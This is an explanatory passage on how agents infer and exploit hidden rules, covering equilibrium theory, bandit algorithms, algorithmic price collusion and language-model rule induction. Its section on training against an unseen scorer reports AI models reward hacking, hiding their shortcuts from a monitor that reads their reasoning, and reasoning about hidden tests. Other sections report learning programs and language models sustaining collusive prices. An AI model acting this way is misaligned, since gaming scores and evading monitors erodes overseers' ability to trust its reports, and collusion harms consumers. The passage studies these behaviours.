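Suppose a newcomer has narrowed the pool's rule down to several payoff-equivalent candidates. The rule is still secret in a literal sense, because the newcomer can't tell which candidate is right. But the secrecy no longer stops the newcomer from choosing the request with the highest payoff. The ambiguity protects the manager only if the best action differs between candidates in a situation the newcomer will actually face.

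They sometimes do. A team with an urgent job worth 200 units might need 80 hours. If the pool refuses all requests above 60, asking for 80 is useless, but if it grants them for a fee of 100 units, asking is well worthwhile. The constant that An and Du's theorem leaves open can matter too. Members of the pool can ignore a flat charge of 5 units a day when they decide how much to request, because they pay it regardless. A team deciding whether to join can't ignore it, and the members' requests contain no trace of it. (It would show up if the newcomer could also see how often teams left.)

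This protection tends to weaken as teams test the rule. Once one team has tried asking for 80 hours, every team that saw the result knows the answer. A manager who keeps changing conditions to keep teams uncertain also gives them the varied environments that Amin and Singh's experimenter wanted. If she keeps conditions constant, more of the rule stays ambiguous, but the teams have little use for the part they don't know. Ambiguity is therefore most useful to her in situations that are rare or where a wrong guess has serious consequences.

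She could also hide each team's requests from the others, so that each team would have to learn from its own payoffs. This is fairly easy in a computing pool but harder on an advertising platform, where customers can see one another's ads.

A regulator is in a weaker position than the teams. An and Du suggest that regulators could use methods like theirs to check opaque platforms for fairness, and warn that participants could use them for manipulation or collusion. A participant only needs to know which action works best, but a regulator may need to know whether a platform takes a small fee from everyone or a ruinous fine from one customer in a hundred. These two rules can lead participants to behave in exactly the same way. In such cases, secrecy may do little to prevent gaming while still keeping the regulator from learning the rule.

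## Rules that agents never trigger, and so never learn

Suppose the manager of the computing pool abolishes the 60-machine-hour cut-off and tells nobody. Every team has learned to ask for 60 hours a day, either by having larger requests refused or by copying other teams, so every team keeps asking for 60 and getting it. The teams see no evidence that the cut-off is gone, and they could go on obeying it for years.

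Outcomes give agents information only about the parts of a rule that their behaviour triggers. This is a serious problem for the premise that agents see enough outcomes to learn a rule. Repetition alone doesn't help, because a thousand grants at 60 hours reveal no more about 61 hours than one grant does.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. But they may stay wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. A Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind, requires that her choice actually be the best. The teams are not in a Nash equilibrium, because any team with a use for 80 hours could get them by asking. Different mistaken beliefs can lead teams to ask for only 60, with one expecting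 a refusal if it asks for more, another a fine and a third expulsion.

It is hard to say when self-confirming and Nash equilibria lead to the same behaviour. Levine and Fudenberg proposed conditions under which they would, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample.

### Giving up too early

Occasional tests can reveal such a rule, but a test can lower the agent's reward, and an agent that weighs this loss correctly may still stop testing before it learns the rule. Economists study this problem with the *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies it to a seller who has to choose between prices without knowing how well each will sell. Even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse price.

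Suppose that a small request to the pool always succeeds and is worth 0.5, while a large request is worth 1 if granted and nothing otherwise. The pool grants a fixed share of large requests at random. The team initially considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and it values a payoff on any day at three-quarters of the same payoff a day earlier. Its best strategy uses the *Gittins index*, which is the sure daily payoff that would be as attractive as the uncertain option, counting what the team might learn by trying it. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces figures from John Gittins's 1979 paper, which give an index of 0.62 for an option the team has never tried and 0.43 after one failure.

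The team should therefore make one large request, because 0.62 is more than 0.5. If the pool refuses it, the team should never make another. Suppose the pool actually grants 80% of large requests. One team in five is refused on its first try and gives up. Another 3% get a grant followed by two refusals, which lowers the index to 0.46, and they give up too. So at least 23% of teams settle for 0.5 a day when they could have averaged 0.8, and they never find out, because making small requests doesn't show them how often large ones are granted.

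Teams that are too optimistic about large requests keep making them and learn that they were wrong, so the mistakes that last are mostly pessimistic. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, proves a version of this for someone who must either cross grass that may hide a snake or take a long detour. An optimal walker switches to the detour only after a bite, and once on the detour never goes back to crossing. If snakes are rare enough that a walker who knew the true risk would cross, a walker who has stopped crossing always overestimates the danger.

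Suppose that asking for 80 hours gains a team 20 units if it triggers no penalty and loses it 180 if it does. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a penalty is below 10%. If the true chance is 2%, any optimal learner that has stopped asking must believe the chance is at least 10%, which is at least five times too high.

An agent can also keep seeing new outcomes without correcting a mistake. Suppose a seller has no costs and average sales are 100 minus the price, so the best price is 50 and brings in 2,500. The seller believes that sales are 150 minus three times the price, and so charges 25 and expects to sell 75. Average sales at that price are 75, so the seller has no reason to doubt the belief, but revenue is only 1,875. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that such a belief can persist with a probability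 close to 1 even if the seller values information, and however patient the seller is, provided the seller is sure enough of it to begin with. Trying a slightly different price would cost the seller very little but would also provide very little information.

### Penalties that nobody has tested

The abolished cut-off is a feared penalty that does not exist. Amir Aczel's supposed caution point for tax deductions may have been another. A filer who stayed below it could not have learned from experience whether it was real, and might have left out legitimate expenses.

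If the penalty does exist but nobody has triggered it, the agents' experience is the same, so the manager gets the same restraint from the teams whether or not she would ever punish them. But the teams need some reason to fear the penalty, such as an announcement or a rumour. A penalty that nobody suspects doesn't deter anyone, and it may do harm years later, when a team with a new project innocently asks for 80 hours and loses its access.

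Severe penalties are harder to test. Suppose a team gets 60 units of benefit a day from 60 hours, would get 80 from 80 hours, and values each day at 99% of the previous one. It suspects that the pool punishes every request for 80 hours with a refusal and a fine of 200 units. If it asks and is punished, it loses 260 units once, which is the fine plus that day's benefit. If the request is granted, it gains 20 more units every day from then on, worth 2,000 units today. The team should therefore make the request unless it thinks the penalty is more than about 88% likely. A less patient team, which values each day at 90% of the previous one, should make it only if the chance of the penalty is below 43%.

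If the penalty is expulsion, the team may not get a second test. It must choose between a certain 60 units a day and a gamble that yields either 80 a day or nothing, so it should test only if the chance of expulsion is below 25%. Patience doesn't change this threshold, because it increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. A random penalty is even harder to rule out, because one unpunished request is only weak evidence that there is no penalty.

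Agents can still learn a hidden rule when outcomes arrive late or mixed together, but learning can be very slow. Suppose the pool sends each team one bill a year. The bill includes a hidden charge of 5 units for every request above 60 hours, and the rest of it varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 100 units. If a team makes 20 such requests in some years and none in others, the charge changes its bill by 100 units. The team needs about eight years of each kind before that difference amounts to two standard errors. It could detect the charge in two years by making 100 such requests in one year and none in the other, but the charge would then add 500 units to its bill.

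An unknown rule can therefore keep deterring agents, because those who fear a penalty avoid the actions that would reveal whether it exists. But they also avoid harmless actions. If the manager says only that the pool expels teams for "excessive" requests, a cautious team may stop at 30 hours when she would have granted 60, leaving machines idle. Since she sees only requests for 30 hours, she may also wrongly conclude that nobody needs more.

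### Newcomers, accidents and bystanders

New agents have not yet learned to be afraid, or may want to check what others have told them. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, imagine a society that teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happens and find that lightning strikes them no more often than before, so the belief would not last.

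The Code of Hammurabi relied on a less direct belief. Under its second law, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was executed and lost his own. In the model, the river drowns the innocent as often as the guilty, so an accuser would do better to name an enemy than the real criminal. But accusers believe the river spares the innocent, so they tell the truth, and the risk of drowning deters crime. Young criminals correctly learn from experience that crime leaves them worse off. An accuser would have to make a false accusation to discover that the river drowns the innocent too. Crimes are so rare that he would seldom get to use this knowledge, so even a patient accuser doesn't experiment.

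*Superstition and Rational Learning* concludes that a false belief is much more durable if people can test it only after somebody has done something unusual. If refusals are rare, the pool's teams might soon learn what happens to a request for 61 hours but keep a false belief about what happens to a team that appeals a refusal.

Accidents are similarly limited in what they reveal. Suppose each of ten teams mistypes a request once in a thousand days and asks for too much. About every 100 days, one of them triggers the penalty for a first offence, and the others may hear of it. A harsher penalty for a second offence by the same team within a week would be triggered only about once in 39 years. In the Hammurabi model, likewise, the belief about the river survives at any given level of patience if crimes that happen for other reasons are rare enough. If the crime rate stays fixed and agents become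 patient enough, the belief breaks down.

If the pool expels a team publicly, the other teams can learn from the penalty even though the expelled team is gone. But some team has to test the rule first, and each would prefer that another did it. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, construct a game in which two players could each take a risk and find out how a third would respond. Each waits for the other, and neither ever finds out, however patient they are and however long they live. Uneventful rounds make both more pessimistic, because they assume that the third player's visible choices indicate the hidden ones. The example depends on rather special beliefs, but the temptation to let someone else take the risk seems fairly common.

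Agents can sometimes judge a threat without testing it. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) refine self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use what they know about one another's payoffs to predict untested responses. A team might reasonably doubt that the manager would expel the customer who pays for half the machines. Such reasoning is less helpful if software imposes the penalty automatically, or if the teams don't know what the manager wants.

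### How far patience helps

A patient agent has more future in which to use what it learns, so it should experiment more. Fudenberg and He show that as an agent becomes more patient, this extra experimentation can shrink the gap between what it earns and what it would earn with full information towards zero, whatever the truth is. In large populations where newcomers replace those who leave, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium as agents become patient and long-lived. For these results to hold, the agents' initial beliefs must not rule anything out or link different unknowns too strongly.

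In one example, commuters choose between two roads. The first always has a half-hour delay. On the second, the chance of an hour's delay equals the share of commuters who use it, and otherwise there is no delay. Newcomers think the second road has a 75% chance of a delay. If they value each day at less than a third of the day before, nobody ever tries the second road, even though it would have been clear.

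Very patient commuters do try the second road, and about half of them end up using it. Its average delay is then also half an hour, so the average commuter saves no time. The average delay across all commuters is lowest, at just over 26 minutes, when only a quarter of them use the second road, and a toll on that road can achieve this. Correcting a false fear helps an individual, but here a choice that is harmless for one commuter does harm when everybody makes it.

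Some beliefs keep an agent from ever trying a better option, however patient it is. In another of Fudenberg and He's examples, an agent is 90% sure that option A always pays exactly 0.5 and option B always pays nothing. The remaining 10% covers every other possibility. In fact, A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 1. The agent never tries B because it prefers to wait until A pays something other than 0.5, which would disprove the pessimistic theory without the agent having to risk earning nothing from B. That never happens, and each payment of 0.5 makes the agent more confident in the theory.

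Kaji and colleagues' result is compatible with Fudenberg and He's because their assumptions differ. Fudenberg and He keep the agent's initial beliefs fixed while its patience grows, whereas the mistaken seller starts out as confident as the mistake requires. The outcome also depends on whether the agent discounts the future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that an agent following the Gittins rule may stop learning too early only if it does, and cites a 1981 proof that learning is complete otherwise. These results are about ideal learners, so they don't show how often real people or firms keep fearing a penalty that doesn't exist.

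### Simulators and shared records

If the manager gave the teams a simulator running an exact copy of the pool's software, any of them could find the cut-off in seven requests without losing a day's work, and could trigger an expulsion without having to leave the real pool. A simulator that the teams built themselves would be much less useful, because it would contain only what they already believed about the rule. If they all expected a penalty at 61 hours, their simulator would impose one whether or not the real pool did.

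Shared records help most when outcomes are noisy, or when a penalty removes the agent who triggered it. The team with the annual bill needed 16 years to detect the hidden charge, but 16 similar teams could detect it in one year by comparing their bills, if half of them made large requests and half did not. Sharing doesn't help if every team asks for 60 hours or fewer. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments or competitors' actions could change their conclusion, because these can all create variation that the agent would not choose to create.

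### Learning the rule together

Agents who face the same unknown rule could also agree to investigate it. Wiseman (2005), in *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions*, studies players who repeat a game without knowing which of several payoff tables is in force. Everyone sees all the actions and anything that anyone learns about the table. If the players are patient enough, they can, in equilibrium, experiment, learn which table they face and earn close to any average payoffs that are possible under that table and give each player at least as much as she could secure on her own. They do almost as well as if they had known the rule. Wiseman (2012), in *A partial folk theorem for games with private learning*, extends this to players who see their own payoffs privately, along with a noisy public signal.

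In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) also let the players be unsure how actions affect what everyone observes. In one of their examples, two players would both gain from cooperating but don't know which of their two actions is cooperative. They find out in the first round, and from then on they can cooperate under the threat of retaliation.

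Fudenberg and Yamamoto's general result requires signals that reveal the true state even if any one player departs from the plan. This requirement can fail when bad conditions produce the same signals as bad behaviour. Suppose two partners don't know whether one partner's effort raises the chance of success by 20 or 10 percentage points. If the true figure is 10, steady work produces the same results as working half the time would if it were 20. The other partner then can't punish idleness in one state without sometimes punishing honest work in the other. In cases like this, the equilibria that Fudenberg and Yamamoto study can fall well short of what the partners could achieve if they knew the state.

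The pool's teams could likewise take turns making large requests and share any fines, so that they don't all wait for someone else to go first. But the theorems show only that such an equilibrium exists, and the teams would still have to agree on it. The theorems also assume that the same players stay in the game forever, so they don't cover a test that ends in expulsion. For that, the other teams would need another way to compensate the team that took the risk.

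## Exploiting a rule without being able to state it

So far, the teams in the computing pool have collected outcomes and looked for the rule behind them. A team can also exploit a hidden rule without knowing what it is, by repeating the requests that have worked well and making fewer of those that have not. Making a rule too complicated to work out may therefore help the designer little.

### Learning from payoffs alone

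The usual yardstick for such an agent is regret, its shortfall against the best single action. If xₜ(a) is what action a would have paid in round t, and the agent chose aₜ, its regret after T rounds is

maxₐ Σ xₜ(a) − Σ xₜ(aₜ).

The agent can't calculate its regret, because it sees only the payoff of the action it chose. The Exp3 algorithm, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in its standard form in 2002, still keeps the expected regret small.

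Suppose a team chooses each day among ten requests, for 10, 20 and so on up to 100 machine-hours. It counts a grant of 60 hours as a payoff of 0.6 and a refusal as 0, since Exp3 needs payoffs between 0 and 1. Each of the K actions starts with a weight of 1, and the team repeats four steps:

1. Give each action a the probability p(a) = (1 − γ)w(a)/W + γ/K, where w(a) is its weight, W is the total weight and γ is a small number that reserves some probability for every action.
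2. Pick an action at random with these probabilities and observe its payoff x.
3. Divide x by p(a), the probability of the action picked.
4. Multiply the weight of that action by exp(γx/(Kp(a))) and leave the other weights alone.

The division makes up for how rarely the team tries an action. If the team makes a request one day in ten, that request gets ten times the credit on that day, so on average it gets the same credit as if the team had made it every day.

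For 10,000 days, the best value of γ is about 0.037. If the team asks for 60 hours on the first day and gets them, the payoff of 0.6 counts as 6, because it is divided by the 0.1 probability of making that request. The weight on 60 rises by 2.2%, which raises the probability of asking for 60 again from 10% to about 10.2%. After many such steps, the team asks for 60 nearly every day.

The expected regret is at most (e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ. The first term, which grows with γ, accounts for regret from experimenting and from reacting too strongly to single outcomes. The second accounts for regret from learning slowly, and it shrinks as γ grows. Choosing γ to make the two terms equal gives a bound of 2.62√(TK ln K). For ten actions, this bound averages 0.13 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.013 over a million.

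These worst-case limits are weak at first. For about 158 rounds the guarantee is worthless, because the permitted loss is as large as everything the team could have earned. A team that acts once a day would need 27 years to complete 10,000 rounds, whereas a team that knew the rule was a single cut-off could find the cut-off in a week. Exp3 is better suited to software that bids in thousands of auctions a day.

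An agent that also saw what the other nine requests would have earned could use a related algorithm, whose regret is at most √(T ln K/2), or about 0.011 per round after 10,000 rounds. Exp3 needs about 137 times as many rounds to guarantee the same regret per round. Hiding the results of untried actions therefore gives the designer more time, at least against agents that assume nothing about the rule.

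Making the rule more complicated doesn't weaken the guarantee, which holds for any sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1, whether the manager uses a cut-off or an arbitrary list of approved numbers. Only the number of actions matters. With all 100 possible requests to choose from, the limit after a million rounds is 0.056 instead of 0.013. At the end, the team has learned only a set of weights. The weight on 60 is higher than the weight on 70, but the weights don't include the cut-off or the reason 70 does worse.

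The guarantee holds even if the rule changes every day. Suppose the manager draws a new cut-off from 1 to 100 each morning. Past refusals don't help predict today's number, but a request for 50 hours succeeds 51% of the time and yields an average of 25.5 hours, more than any of the other nine request sizes. A team that values every hour equally will gradually move towards requests of about that size. The daily draw still serves some of its purpose, because a team that badly needs 20 hours has good reason not to ask for 50.

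Exp3 also keeps the team from giving up on a request too early. With γ at 0.037, the team makes each request at least about 37 times in 10,000 days, so one unlucky refusal can't permanently stop it from making large requests. But if a request for 100 hours leads to expulsion, continuing to try every request will almost certainly get the team expelled.

### Rules that react to the agent

Regret compares the agent's earnings with those of a fixed action on the days as they actually happened. This comparison can mislead badly if the agent's own behaviour changed those days. Suppose the manager treats a team worse on the day after a large request, with these payoffs:

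| | Small request today | Large request today |
|---|---|---|
| Team made a small request yesterday | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Team made a large request yesterday | 0 | 0.2 |

A large request earns 0.2 more today than a small one, whatever the team did yesterday. A team using Exp3 will therefore learn to make large requests and earn about 0.2 a day. It will have almost no regret, because on nearly any day, switching to a small request would have earned nothing that day. But it would have earned 0.8 a day by making small requests from the start.

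*Policy regret* accounts for this by measuring how much more the agent would have earned if it had followed another plan all along and the rule had reacted accordingly. The team's policy regret here is about 0.6 a day. Camara and colleagues recount that work from 2012 showed no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every rule that reacts to the agent. They object that the usual no-regret assumption describes rather odd agents, who are sophisticated enough to achieve low regret but unaware that they should care about policy regret. An agent that pursues low policy regret can look like a bad learner when judged by ordinary regret. A team that always made small requests would have an ordinary regret of 0.2 a day but earn four times as much as the team with no ordinary regret.

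The task becomes manageable if the rule depends only on recent requests. A team could make the same request for ten days before judging it. In the example, ten days of small requests would earn at least 0.72 a day and ten days of large ones at most 0.28, so the better plan would soon be obvious. But expulsion is permanent, so an expelled team has no chance to try a second plan.

Camara and colleagues study a designer who commits to a rule that does not depend on the agent's past responses, which makes ordinary regret and policy regret the same. This makes agents easier to predict, but it also creates conditions in which simple learners do well. A designer who wants to hinder simple learners therefore has some reason to make today's treatment depend on yesterday's requests.

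### Programs that learned to keep prices high

An agent with a little memory can learn how others react to it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this with simulated firms in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020). Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each saw the prices and its own profit but had no information about demand or the game it was playing.

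The programs used *Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. It kept a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all, and updated one of them after each period:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the situation, a the price the program chose, π the profit it earned, s′ the situation that followed, α the learning rate and δ the discount factor, which was 0.95. The last term is the best score available in the next situation. It lets a program learn that a price cut raises profit now but loses more later, which Exp3 cannot do. The programs chose prices mostly at random at first, then did so less often over time.

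In the main version, each unit cost 1 to produce. Two firms that understood the market and competed only once would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues put profits on a scale from 0% for the competitive outcome to 100% for the monopoly. The programs averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in a typical one. That figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

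The programs' strategies also kept prices high. When the researchers made one program cut its price for a single period, the other responded by cutting its own, and the first program's cut was unprofitable. Both prices then rose back to roughly their earlier levels. Nobody had instructed the programs to punish price cuts, and they could communicate only through their prices.

Concealing demand therefore did not stop these programs from exploiting the market, but they learned slowly. In the typical setting, their behavior took about 850,000 periods to stabilize, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

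Language models don't start from nothing in this way. In *Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices in a similar market, and their prices also rose above the competitive level. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews this and later work and reports that the results depend on whether the models can communicate and how their instructions are worded. Kang also cites evidence from outside the laboratory that the adoption of pricing algorithms was associated with higher margins in concentrated markets.

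### Reaching equilibrium without knowing the payoffs

Kang proves a result about agents that have to learn their payoffs while others are learning too. Many theories of learning assume that an agent weighs all its beliefs and picks the best response. Kang thinks *posterior sampling* describes language models better, since they produce their answers by sampling. A posterior-sampling agent picks one explanation at random, according to how probable it currently thinks each one is, and acts as if that explanation were true.

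In Kang's model, each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own payoffs, which are noisy. It has a finite list of strategies the others may be following and a finite list of tables that may describe its own average payoffs. It draws one of each, plans its best response to that pair, and updates its probabilities as new outcomes arrive.

How much an agent loses by acting on a random draw depends on how much probability it still assigns to misleading candidates. Let α be that probability for candidate strategies and δ for candidate payoff tables. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent falls short of the best response to its beliefs about the others by at most 2α + 4δ. For example, if α is 2% and δ is 1%, the loss is at most 0.08. The loss shrinks towards zero as outcomes rule out the misleading candidates. Kang proves that if every agent's behaviour becomes nearly optimal in this way, play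 eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The agents can reach that point without knowing their whole payoff table. They only need to rule out tables that would change their decisions, so payoff-equivalent rules can remain candidates forever, and entries for combinations of actions that nobody plays may stay wrong. Like the teams that use Exp3, these agents may act almost as if they knew the rule without being able to state it.

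The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each agent's list of strategies must include the one the others are following, its list of payoff tables must include the true one, and the evidence must eventually eliminate the wrong candidates that matter. Each agent must also carry out the plans it selects. The proof excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors, and the simplest contests between an inspector and an evader have the same structure. The proof also sets no limit on how long learning takes.

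### What happened when Kang hid the payoffs

Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from Alibaba. Two copies of it played each of five games against each other:

- a coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting points
- the prisoner's dilemma
- a game between two firms that decide when to run promotions
- a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk
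- a game between a seller who may supply bad goods and a buyer who may walk away.

Kang ran each game 20 times for at least 200 rounds and scored rounds 190 to 200. The players did not see the payoff table. After each round, a player learned both actions and its own payoff, with random noise added.

Kang compared three methods. In the first, the model named its next action with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own. In the third, based on posterior sampling, it named the strategy its opponent seemed to be following, and the surrounding program simulated how various replies would turn out over future rounds.

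The looser of two tests checked whether late play matched any equilibrium, including poor ones such as both players defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Even the first method scored 100% in three of the games, 94.5% in the seller's game and 69.1% in the helper's. The stricter test checked whether the players kept to a particular cooperative pattern, which benefits them only if they take future rounds into account. The table shows the percentage of late rounds that matched this pattern.

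| Game | Names an action | Predicts, then acts | Posterior sampling | Posterior sampling, payoffs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 0 | 78.6 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 | 99.5 |
| Promotions | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 | 100 |
| Helper and recipient | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 | 99.5 |
| Seller and buyer | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 | 100 |

Hiding the payoffs lowered the average score for posterior sampling from 99.8% to about 76%, but the players still followed the pattern about three-quarters of the time.

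The players had a good deal of help, however. The prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each player to expect its opponent to follow it. The players also had a set of candidate payoff tables that included the true one. The set was large, because each entry could take nine values, which makes 6,561 tables for a game with four combinations of actions and about 387 million for the promotions game. But the nine values ranged from two standard deviations of the noise below the true value to two above it, so the true value was always in the middle. Agents who face a secret rule outside the laboratory rarely start with candidates this good. The players also knew how the noise behaved. After 64 observations of one combination of actions, they could pick out the right value from their average payoff about 95% of the time.

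The promotions game is also a pricing game. In its cooperative pattern, the two firms take turns running promotions, and if one breaks the pattern, the other starts a two-round price war. This arrangement may not be in their customers' interest. Calvano's programs found their pattern on their own over hundreds of thousands of periods, while Kang's agents had theirs described to them. Kang's experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents can sustain such an arrangement when payoffs are hidden than that they would discover one.

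### Information that a model has but does not report

Language models may also pick up more about an opponent than they can state. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such information inside three open models as they played games. In one game, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed but hidden probabilities. The other games were a version of poker and a game in which one player tries to hide that it does not know a secret word. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the hidden facts from the model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They also asked the model about these facts directly.

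The probes were more accurate than the model's own statements in four of five tests. Such probes might do the inference themselves, so Sobotka and colleagues trained a second probe of the same kind on the raw information in the prompt. It came close to the first in estimating the opponent's probabilities, but did little better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type. The model was therefore doing at least some of the inference.

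The models made poor use of this information. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have improved their payoffs in about 95% of games. Their internal estimates also gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and drifted further from correct Bayesian updating as play went on. A language model therefore may not exploit everything its outcomes reveal, but a designer can't rely on that to protect her secret, because a better model or added software might use the same information. The results are only indirect evidence about hidden rules, because the hidden facts concerned other players and the models could read the payoffs.

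### Training against an unseen scorer

The language models discussed so far adapted only by reading the history of a game, whereas training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a training program has the model produce many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Exp3 does broadly the same thing with its ten weights, but a language model has far more possible actions, and its training lacks Exp3's guarantee. The model does not need a description of the scoring rule, because the scores shape its behaviour directly.

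Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a run in which the scorer could see that reasoning, and looked for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its answers associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

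If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model still acknowledged most of its hacks, but apparently in fewer or milder words.

Invented numbers can illustrate how such an incentive might arise. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point more than an honest attempt but incurs a 2-point penalty if the scorer notices it. If the scorer notices 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the rest, a mentioned shortcut loses 0.8 points on average and an unmentioned one gains 0.6. Training then makes unmentioned shortcuts more likely, whether or not the model has information that its reasoning is being read. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues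 more generally that if an imperfect monitor penalises only the violations it detects, further training can make a model better at evading it.

A model can exploit a scoring rule without working out what the rule is. In Google's run, the model moved towards not mentioning shortcuts rather than towards working honestly. Hiding a scoring rule from a model therefore gives little protection if the rule is also used to train it.

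Other changes during training might have made the model talk less about hacking, but mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer. The evidence is still limited, because the run Google analysed was small and did not contribute to any model it released.

Some models reason explicitly about who may be checking. In an example from OpenAI, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway, but decided to comply after reasoning that the monitor would see. In another, a model facing an impossible coding task speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. A designer who reads such reasoning can at least see that the model is looking for the rule. The Google run is more troubling because the same pressure that changed the model's behaviour also removed some of the evidence from its reasoning.

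Asking an agent what it has learned about a hidden rule may therefore reveal very little, and a designer may learn more by measuring how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how strongly different training pressures make a given trait more common in a model. If a designer's scoring rule rewards something she did not intend, such measurements could show which rule she has actually been enforcing.

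## Language models working out hidden rules from feedback

A language model can also adapt to a hidden rule without further training. It generates text based on its *context*, the text it is currently processing. If the context includes a record of what the model tried and what happened, the model can use that record to choose its next action, while its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

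An ideal version would work like a team's search for the computing pool's cut-off. Suppose the record shows that the pool granted a request for 50 machine-hours and refused one for 75. A single cut-off must then lie between 50 and 74. Fifteen of those 25 numbers would allow a request for 60, so if they are equally likely, that request has a 60% chance. More generally,

P(outcome | record) = Σ P(outcome | rule) × P(rule | record),

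where the sum covers all the candidate rules. A language model may come close to such predictions without listing any rules. Its training gives it some idea of which rules are likely, since people have written a great deal about quotas and limits. It loses what it has learned when the record drops out of its context, but an operator can give the same record to a thousand other copies.

A model that looks for the rule in a fixed set of examples is doing *passive induction*, like a new team studying last year's logs. In *active induction*, the model chooses what to try next. This can be much faster, but only if it chooses good tests, as when a team halves the range with every request.

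### Tests that could refute a guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed that people can be bad at choosing tests to find a hidden rule. His participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Participants tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and then tried triples like 8, 10, 12. These fitted both rules, so they could not reveal that the guess was too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed this, because it fits the real rule but breaks the guessed one.

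*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) draws on Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha's distinction between *positive tests*, cases that should fit the rule if the guess is right, and *negative tests*, cases that should not. Positive tests can refute a guess that is too broad. A team that thinks the pool's cut-off is 80 when it is 60 will ask for 80, get nothing and discover its mistake. But a team that thinks the cut-off is 40 will ask for 40, get it every day and never learn that it could have asked for more.

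Bertolazzi and colleagues built a version of Wason's task with words, because language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the original. In one game, a model starts with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, and has to discover that the rule covers all animals. It has 20 turns to propose other triples or state the rule, and a second copy of the same model gives the answers.

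The researchers tested 12 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of them. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the models without extended reasoning, found it in 41%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with between 66% and 82% for most of the models without extended reasoning. After allowing for differences between models, the odds of success in a game with 70% positive tests were about a fifth of those in a game with 30%. Wrong answers from the second copy made little difference. The study compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

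Good tests are also of limited use to a model that guesses odd rules. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels.

### Right predictions from the wrong rule

An agent can predict most outcomes correctly without having found the rule. If the pool grants requests up to 60 hours and a team thinks the limit is 65, the team will be right about 95 of the 100 possible requests. But if it asks for 65 hours, the most it thinks it can get, it gets nothing. Another team thinks the pool grants only multiples of ten up to 60. It is wrong about 54 of the 100 requests, yet it asks for 60 and gets the most it can. Accuracy across all requests is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent can exploit a rule.

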